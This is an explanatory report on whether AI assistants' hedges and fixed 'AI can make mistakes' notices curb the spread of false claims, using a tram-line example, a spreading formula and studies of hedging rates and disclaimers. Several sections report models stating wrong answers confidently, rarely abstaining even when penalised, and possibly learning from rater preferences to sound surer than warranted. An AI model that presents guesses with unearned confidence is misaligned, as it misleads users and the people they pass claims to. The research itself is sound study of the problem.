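# Do hedges in AI answers reduce the repetition of false claims?

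## What a hedge is and how a false claim travels from an answer to other people

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sometimes make false claims. They sometimes add a hedge to a doubtful statement, which is wording that presents a claim as less than certain, such as "I'm not certain, but". Suppose a woman asks an assistant why the tram line in her town bends beside the old hospital. The assistant answers, "I'm not certain, but the engineers moved the track to avoid a plague pit." There is no plague pit, and the track bends because the engineers followed the street. That evening she tells four friends that the tram goes round a plague pit, and two of them believe her.

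The hedge could have changed this outcome at several points. It might have led her to look the story up, or to doubt it enough to keep quiet. She might have told her friends that the assistant was unsure about it, and they might then have dismissed it. Finding out how often hedges have these effects requires observing what people do, and few studies follow a claim all the way from an AI answer to the people who hear it secondhand.

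Researchers usually call a false answer of this kind a hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) defines AI hallucinations as outputs that look plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. It opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, without a hedge. The system repeated a person's joke rather than inventing a falsehood, but that makes little difference to a reader who believed the answer.

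### Forms of expressed doubt

The term "hedge" comes from linguistics. George Lakoff argued in 1973 that concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges make a statement more or less fuzzy, as Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) recount in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. Bruce Fraser later stressed that hedges let speakers show how committed they are to the truth of what they say, which is the sense that matters for AI answers.

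The shortest hedges are words within the claim itself, such as "may" in "The engineers may have moved the track to avoid a plague pit." Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, call words such as "might" and "could" lexical hedges. They distinguish these from discourse-based hedging, in which a speaker states a limitation outright, such as a study's small sample. An assistant does this when it adds a separate sentence such as "I could find no record of a burial ground at that spot."

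"May have" and "no record" also cast doubt on different things. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. In a criminal trial, doubt about whether the accused is guilty is direct, and doubt about a witness's credibility is indirect. "May have moved the track" expresses direct uncertainty, while "I could find no record" expresses indirect uncertainty. The second hedge is probably more useful to someone who wants to check the claim, because it names what is missing.

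An assistant can also put a number on its doubt, as in "I'm about 40% confident that the engineers moved the track to avoid a plague pit." OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discouraged this in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) asked for conversational phrases such as "I think", "It might be" and "If my sources are correct", and for no percentages unless a user or developer requests them. It also let the model place a qualifier either next to the doubtful passage or at the end of the response, which in a long answer may be several paragraphs away from the claim. OpenAI published a reorganised version on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes the new text as built around five values, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook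 around five core values* that it drops most style rules.

A hedge applies to a particular claim. It can be qualifying words inside the sentence, a separate statement of limits or a stated percentage. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is not a hedge, because it appears on the screen whatever the answer. The woman in the example would see the same warning under a correct date for the opening of the tramway, so it gives her no reason to doubt the claim about the plague pit more than the date.

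An assistant can also abstain, either by declining to answer ("I don't know why the line bends there") or by giving the history of the tramway and leaving out the bend. This gives the user no false claim to repeat, but it also withholds a guess that might have been correct. The 2025 Model Spec ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, a hedged guess is worth giving if it is likely enough to be right, but the ranking alone doesn't determine how likely that is. OpenAI also asked the model to consider how a wrong answer might harm the user, but not how it might affect people the user tells, such as the four friends. If users often repeat what they read, the case for abstaining is stronger than it appears when only the user is considered.

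The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports OpenAI's claim that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits ignorance. OpenAI proposed penalising wrong answers but not abstentions.

### What readers take a hedge to mean

A hedge has no fixed strength. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies suggest that people use and understand the word "possible" for probabilities anywhere between 17% and 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one, and when the consequences are severe, even if the events are equally frequent. An assistant that attaches "possibly" to an alarming false claim may therefore convey less doubt than if it attached the word to a claim about something minor.

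Terranova and colleagues measured this spread for AI answers in seven languages. GPT-5 mini wrote answers to factual questions in wordings that ranged from very unsure to confident. The researchers showed 80 of these answers to ten people per language and asked for the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to give to its own answer. The average range was 39% to 61% in English and 39% to 68% in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest phrases as more confident than English, French or German speakers did. Ordinary readers probably disagree more than these figures show, because the researchers excluded anyone whose ratings strayed too far from the intended level of certainty, including three of the ten Hindi speakers.

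The participants judged how sure the AI seemed, but they were not asked whether they believed its answer. A reader can notice that an assistant is unsure and still believe what it says.

Models also use hedges inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted that sentence. For each phrase, such as "I think", they averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used it. Within one set of questions, the average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they applied the average to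 a different set, the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. "I think" may therefore reflect rather different degrees of confidence in a history answer and a medical answer, and the user cannot tell.

### The path from answer to hearer

The claim "the tram bends to avoid a plague pit" makes sense without the information that the assistant was not certain, so someone can repeat the claim and leave out the uncertainty.

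A British government dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, published in September 2002, shows how claims can lose their hedges. The dossier helped make the case for war, but investigators found no active weapons after the invasion. Van der Bles and colleagues describe the findings of the Butler Review, the official inquiry of 2004. It found no deliberate distortion, but the warnings about uncertainty in the original secret assessments had either disappeared from the dossier or become too faint. The officials who wrote the dossier had those warnings in front of them, so a user who retells an AI answer from memory over dinner may be even more likely to lose its hedges.

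A false claim in an AI answer reaches other people in several steps. The assistant states the claim with or without a hedge (assistants hedge only some of the answers they get wrong). The user may or may not notice the hedge, and believes or doubts the claim. The user then either repeats the claim, in speech, a post, a message or a document, or doesn't. A user who repeats it may leave out the hedge, which is easy to do in speech. Finally, the person who hears or reads the claim believes it or doesn't. Caveat survival is the share of repetitions that keep the hedge, and measuring it takes some judgement. For example, if the woman tells her friends that the tram "apparently" goes round a plague pit, she has replaced the assistant's hedge with a weaker one, and a researcher has to decide in advance how to count that.

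A short formula puts these steps together:

False beliefs among hearers = N × r × m × [k × b1 + (1 − k) × b0]

N is the number of users who receive the false claim, r is the share of them who repeat it, and m is the number of people each repetition reaches. The share of repetitions that keep the hedge is k. The share of hearers who believe the claim is b1 if they hear it with the hedge and b0 if they hear it without. The bracket is the average of these two belief rates, weighted by k.

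The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant gives 1,000 users a false claim with no hedge. One in five repeats it (r = 0.20), each to ten people, and half of those people believe it (b0 = 0.5). That makes 2,000 hearers and 1,000 false beliefs. If the assistant instead hedges the claim for all 1,000 users, fewer repeat it (r = 0.16), and only 30% of the hearers who get the hedge along with the claim believe it (b1 = 0.3). The number of false beliefs then depends on how often users pass on the hedge with the claim.

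| Case | r | k | Hearers | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 0.20 | – | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Hedge, always dropped | 0.16 | 0 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Hedge, kept one time in three | 0.16 | 1/3 | 1,600 | about 693 |
| Hedge, always kept | 0.16 | 1 | 1,600 | 480 |

If the hedge survives one in three retellings, it prevents about 307 false beliefs. It prevents about 200 of these because some users keep the claim to themselves, and the other 107 because some hearers receive the doubt along with the claim. A hedge can therefore prevent some false beliefs even if nobody passes it on, provided that it makes users less willing to repeat the claim.

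A hedge could also make an assistant look careful, and users might then repeat its claims more readily. In a study that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, students who read news articles about cancer research rated scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists themselves acknowledged the limits of their findings. A repeat of the study with people recruited in shopping malls found no such gain for the scientists. In the example, where the hedge survives one time in three, r would have to rise from 0.20 to above 0.23 before hedging produced more false beliefs than not hedging.

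The formula has no symbol for the user's own belief because that belief acts through r. If 60% of users believe the unhedged claim, 30% of believers repeat it, and 5% of doubters repeat it anyway, then r is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. If the hedge lowers belief to 45% and changes nothing else, r falls to about 0.16. The formula counts only the first hearers, although they may tell others. It also assumes that a claim repeated without its hedge is as convincing as one that never had a hedge. That may be too pessimistic, since a user who doubts a claim may repeat it with less conviction.

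### Belief, sharing intention and observed sharing

Researchers measure belief by asking people how accurate a claim is, and sharing intention by asking whether they would share it. They measure observed sharing by recording what people post, forward or tell someone else.

The answers need not agree. The woman in the example might doubt the plague pit but tell the story anyway because it is a good one, while one of her friends believes it and never mentions it again. People can also state an intention without acting on it, and being asked about sharing may make them more careful than they would be at dinner. Sharing intention can roughly stand in for r, but it cannot provide m or k because nobody has passed the claim on yet. Observed sharing can provide all three if the researchers keep the exact wording, which is easy with posts and much harder with speech.

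Whatever the measure, a study has to include true claims as well as false ones, because assistants hedge some correct answers and a hedge can make people doubt a true claim too. Researchers use "discernment" for the gap between how often people believe or share true items and how often they believe or share false ones. To use invented figures again, suppose that without hedges people repeat 30% of an assistant's true claims and 20% of its false ones, a gap of ten points. If the assistant hedges everything and repetition of both falls by a fifth, the rates become 24% and 16%. Fewer false claims circulate, but the gap shrinks to eight points and the mix of true and false claims that people repeat stays the same. If the assistant hedges only the false claims, the rates are 30% and 16%, and the gap widens to fourteen points. A study that measured only false claims would find the same fall, from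 20% to 16%, in both cases.

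## How often assistants hedge the answers they get wrong

A hedge can only limit the spread of the false claims it accompanies. The tram example assumed that the assistant hedged the plague-pit story for all 1,000 users, which cut the number of false beliefs from 1,000 to about 693 if the hedge survived one retelling in three. Real assistants hedge some of their false claims and state the others flatly. If 500 users get the hedged version and 500 get the flat one, the first group ends up with about 347 false beliefs and the second with 500, for a total of about 847 instead of 693.

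The share of false claims that carry a hedge is the assistant's coverage, c. With coverage included, the formula becomes:

False beliefs among hearers = N × m × [c × r1 × (k × b1 + (1 − k) × b0) + (1 − c) × r0 × b0]

r1 is the share of users who repeat the claim after reading it with a hedge (0.16 in the example), and r0 is the share who repeat it after reading it without one (0.20). Every ten percentage points of coverage prevent about 31 false beliefs per 1,000 users. Better wording can't make up for low coverage. If an assistant hedges one false claim in ten, even a hedge that stopped every reader from repeating the claim would leave 900 false beliefs. The formula may also overstate the benefit of hedging, because it assumes that hedging some claims doesn't make the unhedged ones more believable.

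### How a model arrives at a hedge

A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can combine these probabilities into a score for the whole answer. The method is cheap, but companies usually keep the probabilities hidden, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*

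Liu and Cohan used repeated sampling, which needs only the model's answers. A second model judges whether each new answer contradicts the original sentence, and the estimated confidence is 1 minus the share that do. If six out of ten new answers give another reason for the bend in the tram line, the model's estimated confidence that a plague pit caused it is 0.4. Because each estimate takes ten extra answers, Liu and Cohan treat the method as an offline check, not something an assistant does mid-conversation.

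Researchers can also ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100, or ask it whether its answer is true and record the probability it assigns to "true". Either score comes from the same model as the answer, so a gap in the model's knowledge can affect both.

A model writes "I think" in an ordinary answer because its training has made the phrase likely at that point, as with every other word it writes. The hedge needn't come from any of these measurements.

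This can go wrong even when the wording matches the model's confidence. If the plague pit is a popular local legend that appears throughout the model's training data, all ten repeated answers may mention it, and the estimated confidence would be 1.0. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful calibration, where a model's wording matches its own estimated confidence, from factual calibration, where its confidence matches how often it is right. A faithfully calibrated model would state the legend without a hedge.

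Perhaps more often, the model has some doubt but its wording fails to show it. Liu and Cohan found that a model's average confidence differs little from one hedging phrase to another, although its confidence in individual sentences generally ranges from 0 to 1. For most models, the order of phrases by confidence was similar from one set of questions to the next, but much of that agreement came from counting "no hedge at all" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation (1 means an identical order) fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, a reader learns more from whether the model hedged than from which hedge it chose.

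### Whether hedging words follow accuracy

Unlike Liu and Cohan, who compared hedges with the model's own confidence, Tao and colleagues compared them with the right answers. That comparison matters more to someone deciding whether to repeat a claim. They paid crowd workers to rate hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small model to predict the ratings, so they could score the wording of any answer. They then asked a range of models three sets of factual questions.

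Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by how confident they sound, then averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. GPT-5 mini answered about 20% of the short, difficult questions in SimpleQA correctly, and its error was 0.48, meaning the confidence of its wording was off by 48 percentage points on average. Adding an instruction to hedge when uncertain reduced the error to 0.34, compared with 0.26 when confidence was estimated from repeated sampling. The same instruction reduced the error of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b only from 0.66 to 0.63.

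Tao and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. GPT-5 mini scored 0.76 on SimpleQA without the instruction and 0.81 with it, but only 0.54 and 0.60 on the easier NQ-Open. A refusal counts as zero confidence, so a model that often declines when it would have been wrong scores well even if it rarely hedges.

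Training can improve on prompting. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on hedged answers, which improved both its calibration and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues point out that, in earlier attempts, some prompts lowered accuracy and training on fixed sentence templates produced stilted, repetitive text.

Their own method has two stages. In the first, the model gives every sentence a confidence score, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the scores agree with the results of repeated sampling. The model also predicts this agreement, and among the better answers, training gives more weight to those where the prediction was accurate. In the second stage, another model rewrites the answer with a hedge to match each score. The extra weighting improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning while maintaining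 accuracy. Because the method mainly aims to reflect the model's own confidence, a legend that the model repeats every time could still appear without a hedge.

### Counts of hedged and unhedged errors

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement of coverage in *Wrong with Confidence*. In May 2026 they asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, telling them to answer "accurately and concisely". The instructions did not mention uncertainty, so any hedges were unprompted. Two raters marked each answer as right or wrong and coded its wording.

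The assistants hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers. The share ranged from 17.5% for Nemotron 3 Super to 39.2% for Gemma 4 31B. These figures probably understate hedging a little, because the raters grouped mild qualifiers such as "likely" with plain statements. The request for concise answers may also have reduced hedging.

The researchers also asked each question with something essential left out. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", which a model could answer only by guessing which chief the user meant. The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of these cases. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Although missing information is a clear reason for doubt, the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions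 and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the assumption behind the guess or mentioned the missing information.

Older audits found that deployed assistants hedged a smaller share of their wrong answers. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave ChatGPT's search feature 200 quotations from news articles and asked where each came from. *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2024) reports that 153 answers were partly or wholly wrong. Only seven answers contained a qualifier such as "it's possible" or an admission that the tool couldn't find the article.

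The Tow Center repeated the exercise in early 2025 with eight AI search tools and 1,600 queries (CJR, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, never declined to answer, and signalled doubt 15 times, so it hedged at most about 11% of its wrong answers. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered more queries correctly than the free ones but also got more wrong, because they declined less often.

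Asking for the source of a pasted passage isn't a typical use of these tools, and the Tow Center ran each query only once. It chose passages that an ordinary Google search could find within the first three results, so a user told that the tool had found no source could easily have found it with Google.

The table applies these rates to the tram example. The last column shows the best case, in which every user who repeats a hedged claim also repeats the hedge.

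| Wrong answers from | Coverage | False beliefs per 1,000 users, hedge kept one time in three | Hedge always kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search, 2024 | 5% | 986 | 976 |
| ChatGPT search, 2025 (upper limit) | 11% | 966 | 942 |
| Five open-weight models, 2026 | 25% | 924 | 872 |
| Gemma 4 31B, the highest of the five | 39% | 880 | 796 |
| Half of all false claims | 50% | 847 | 740 |
| All false claims | 100% | 693 | 480 |

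The evidence suggests that current open-weight models hedge about a quarter of their wrong answers to short questions, and none of these counts reaches a half. The range for commercial assistants is wider because their counts date from 2024 and 2025, and the models have changed since. If models hedge a quarter of their wrong answers, hedging prevents fewer than 80 of the 1,000 false beliefs in the main case. Even that estimate assumes that models hedge the claims people like to repeat as often as the dull ones, which none of these studies measured. In long answers, a single hedge may also cover only one of several false claims.

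### Guessing instead of declining

An assistant that declines when it doesn't know has fewer false claims to hedge. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots monthly on false claims in the news, using prompts that are neutral, that assume the claim is true, or that try to get around the chatbot's safeguards. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, the share of responses containing false information rose from 18% in 2024, when the ten chatbots declined some prompts, to 35% in 2025, when they answered all of them. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's stayed the same. The end of refusals doesn't explain the whole rise, because chatbots had also gained web search, which improved some answers but drew others from unreliable sites. The reported figures don't separate hedged false claims from those stated without hedges.

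*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures how readily a model guesses. The model answers difficult factual questions without web access and is instructed to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A grading model sorts each reply into correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect replies divided by the number of replies not graded correct, which is different from the share of all replies that are incorrect.

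The benchmark's current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers were 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions.

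None of these rates measures coverage, because the grading scheme that Jackson and colleagues published has no category for hedged wording. In one of its examples, the assistant answers that it doesn't know who devised a philosophical thought experiment but suggests "Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The grader must count this as not attempted, although Ginet is correct. A wrong answer with "probably" in front of it doesn't fit that category and would presumably count as incorrect, the same as one without a hedge. Two models with the same rate could therefore hedge very different shares of their errors.

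OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows that a model can avoid many wrong answers by declining more questions, while losing few correct ones. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong.

If 1,000 people each asked one such question and the claims spread as in the tram example, o4-mini would give 750 of them a false claim. This would lead to 750 false beliefs among hearers if it hedged none of its errors, and about 520 if it hedged all of them. Even with no hedges, gpt-5-thinking-mini would lead to about 260. SimpleQA consists of questions that models find hard, so the difference between the two models would be smaller on everyday questions.

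In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medicine and science questions. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer and allowed them to abstain. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so high that they would have scored better by abstaining from every question.

### Hedges on correct answers

Hedges are informative only if an assistant uses them more often when it is wrong than when it is right. An assistant that hedged everything would cover all its wrong answers, but its hedges would carry no information, and users might learn to ignore them. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, the models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. About 200 answers were hedged, and roughly 72 of those were correct. A user who repeated only unhedged answers would have dropped those 72 true answers and still passed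 on about 390 false ones. The AUROC was 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Hedging at these rates does little to improve discernment. In the invented example used earlier, hedging every false claim and no true one widened the gap from 10 points to 14. With the hedging rates that Sadi and colleagues found, people in that example would repeat 29.3% of the true claims and 19.0% of the false ones, a gap of 10.3 points.

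*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) proposes that a model place an explicit marker of uncertainty in its reasoning, separate from the wording of its answer. The paper's examples still include correct answers with a marker and wrong answers without one. Making a model quicker to express doubt will usually leave fewer wrong answers unmarked but more correct answers marked, unless the model also gets better at distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't.

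### Why models might prefer to sound sure

One explanation for why assistants hedge few of their wrong answers is that developers train them partly on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. If raters prefer confident answers to hedged ones, the assistant learns to drop its hedges.

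*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human preferences discourages hedging, and that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. The argument is plausible, but the essay reports no experiment of its own. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" would also discourage hedging, even if raters had no such preference. Sadi and colleagues found the pattern such benchmarks would produce, but they tested only finished models and say they can't identify the cause. Counting the hedges in the same model's wrong answers before and after training on human preferences would show how much of the effect comes from the raters.

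## General warnings that AI can make mistakes

In every count described so far, assistants stated most of their false claims without a hedge. A general warning covers those claims too, because the same line appears with every answer. In January 2026 ChatGPT's line was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information," as Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues record in *AI talking science*.

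### How a fixed notice could stop a false claim

For this warning to keep the plague-pit story from spreading, the woman in the tram example has to notice it, decide that it applies to the answer she is reading, look up the tram line elsewhere, and believe what she finds over what the assistant told her. Some users will drop out at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of users notice the warning, 40% of those apply it to the answer they are reading, half of those check, and 80% of the checkers find the error and accept it. The warning then stops 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8% of users, or 80 in 1,000, from believing the claim. Some others may not check but feel doubtful enough not to repeat it.

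The hardest step for users is probably applying such a general warning to a particular answer. Many users also already know that AI can make mistakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 82% of participants knew that language models hallucinate, and 68% had encountered hallucinations themselves.

### An early experiment on belief and sharing

In 2024 Mahjabin Nahar of Pennsylvania State University and colleagues published an experiment with 419 people that measured sharing as well as belief. They had GPT-3.5 write a genuine answer, a slightly false one and a grossly false one to each of a set of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong. For a question about the colour of the Sun, the genuine answer was white, the slightly false one was a "pale violet hue", and the grossly false one was a brilliant neon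 green that space agencies were keeping secret.

Some participants saw the answers with the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts," and others saw no warning. Everyone rated how accurate each answer was and could press buttons to like, dislike or share it.

The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the false answers and raised the number of dislikes. It did not significantly lower ratings of the genuine answers, so people distinguished better between the two. Sharing hardly changed (F = 0.07, p = .80; F averages about 1 when a treatment has no effect).

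People who doubted an answer could press dislike, which takes almost no effort and may have felt like enough. Few people may have wanted to share these answers anyway, which would leave the warning little room to reduce sharing. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, up to about a fifth of a standard deviation if half of the 419 people saw the warning.

This is an early result from an older model, and the researchers asked it for the errors. A false claim that the Sun is neon green is easier to doubt than one about a plague pit under a tram line. The share button didn't send anything, so the experiment measured something closer to intention to share than to actual sharing. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested search results instead of warnings and did not measure sharing.

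### Tests of trust and reliance

Greussing and colleagues tested a disclaimer on 508 adults in Germany in October 2023. Participants imagined a friend asking for advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read a conversation about it with a chatbot called ChatAI. In half of the conditions, a disclaimer first stated that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The other half were controls. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (p = .114) or how credible they found the information (p = .152). It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitudes to chatbots had an effect on perceived trustworthiness about eight times as large as the disclaimer's.

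More than half of the participants (55%) failed the question that checked whether they had taken in what they were told about the data sources. The effects stayed non-significant when Greussing and colleagues excluded those people, so failure to notice the disclaimer doesn't seem to explain the result. Everything the chatbot told people about sunscreen was true, so the disclaimer did no harm by leaving their belief intact, but the experiment can't show how a disclaimer would affect belief in a false answer.

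ChatGPT's own notice also had no clear effect on medical students. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 students were each given three ambiguous cases with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with the notice either halving or doubling the odds of a change. Students also rarely followed ChatGPT even without the notice, so there was little reliance for it to reduce.

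Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a disclaimer changed behaviour on one of two tasks. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for getting it right. The LSAT advice was right about half the time.

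One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a fixed ending that began "Remember to verify this information" and warned that the model might not know the user's context. A third saw the advice with the words the model had given a low probability highlighted, and a fourth saw advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. The table covers the LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

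| Form of the advice | Switched to it when it was right | Switched to it when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed wrong advice as readily as right advice. On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly (p = .04). The highlighting and the implied answers reduced switching to wrong advice even more, but people also seemed to follow right advice less often. On the jars, the disclaimer's ratio was higher than that of plain advice by every measure, but never significantly. Bo and colleagues compared the disclaimer with plain advice twelve times, and only two of the comparisons were significant at p < .05, so the LSAT result is encouraging but not firm. The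 groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly on either task.

The disclaimer may have worked better here than elsewhere because it was part of the advice and urged people to verify it, whereas ChatGPT's notice is at the edge of the screen. Participants had also already given their own answer, so they had something to compare with the advice. The woman who asked about the tram had no answer of her own. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out factual questions because people either know the answer or don't, but false claims like the plague pit come from factual questions.

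### Doubting, checking and relying

These experiments mostly measure what people finally did or believed, so it is hard to tell why a notice failed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026), a review, separates three things that researchers often treat as one. Doubting means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Checking means comparing it with another source, which may not reveal the error. Relying means letting the answer affect a decision. A user can doubt an answer and rely on it anyway, or reject it without checking anything.

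All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, six also examine checking, two also examine doubt, and none examines all three. If a notice leaves reliance unchanged, users may have overlooked it, seen it and not bothered to check, or checked and failed to find the error. Larger type might help users who overlooked the notice, and links to sources might help those who didn't bother to check, but neither would do much if the sources repeat the error.

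Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. They cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues as direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but that experiment didn't measure awareness of errors, and its disclaimer did change behaviour on the LSAT questions. Better support comes from an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025), also in the review, in which discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. It is the only one of the review's 18 studies for which the table lists sharing intentions as an outcome.

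Whether people check an AI answer depends more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a web search button. Half the answers were wrong. People could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited. For every question, 82 people opened at least one website that was not an AI tool, while 63 never did and only 54 did so for some questions but not others.

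People were not detectably more or less likely to open such a site when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open one, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so the session may have influenced it. Participants probably also checked more than people do at home, because they had a search button and earned a bonus for accuracy. None of them saw a general warning, so the experiment can't show whether one would have prompted the 63 who never looked to do so.

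People who visited more ordinary websites were not more accurate, but those who tended to consult other AI tools were. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, such as which non-primate animal was first shown to recognise itself in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many websites and chatbots wrongly give Asian elephants because of a later, more famous study.

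In their follow-up study, Nahar and colleagues showed 560 people true and false answers. Some people also saw Google results for the same question, and others ran the search themselves. Both groups rated the false answers as less accurate than people without search results did. Those who ran their own search also rated the true answers as more accurate. For a legend like the plague pit, the effect would depend on whether the first results debunk or repeat it.

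### The case for notices and the case against

A fixed notice takes one line of text and doesn't depend on knowing which answers are wrong, something assistants are bad at judging. The notice is also true. It may teach something to people new to chatbots, and to people like the 18% of participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* who did not know about hallucinations.

General warnings give companies less legal protection than they may appear to. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The ruling doesn't settle whether a prominent warning would have protected the airline, but it suggests that a company can't rely on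 customers to check a chatbot's answers for themselves.

Bo and colleagues expect their disclaimer to become less effective with long use because of alarm fatigue, in which people start to ignore warnings that usually prove unnecessary. They think it would suit new or occasional users best. Their participants saw it four times, whereas a daily ChatGPT user sees that product's notice thousands of times. Moving the notice around the screen may not help much. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect of placement in a survey of 52 people, some of whom took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The survey is weak evidence, partly because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even on texts without one, compared with 3.26 on texts with a banner at the top.

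The other weakness is that the notice is not specific. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people learned where an AI system tends to fail and became better at catching its errors on three kinds of task. Without marking individual claims, a company could warn that its assistant often invents reasons for local landmarks. The woman would then at least know which part of her answer to distrust, though a hedge on the claim itself would be more specific.

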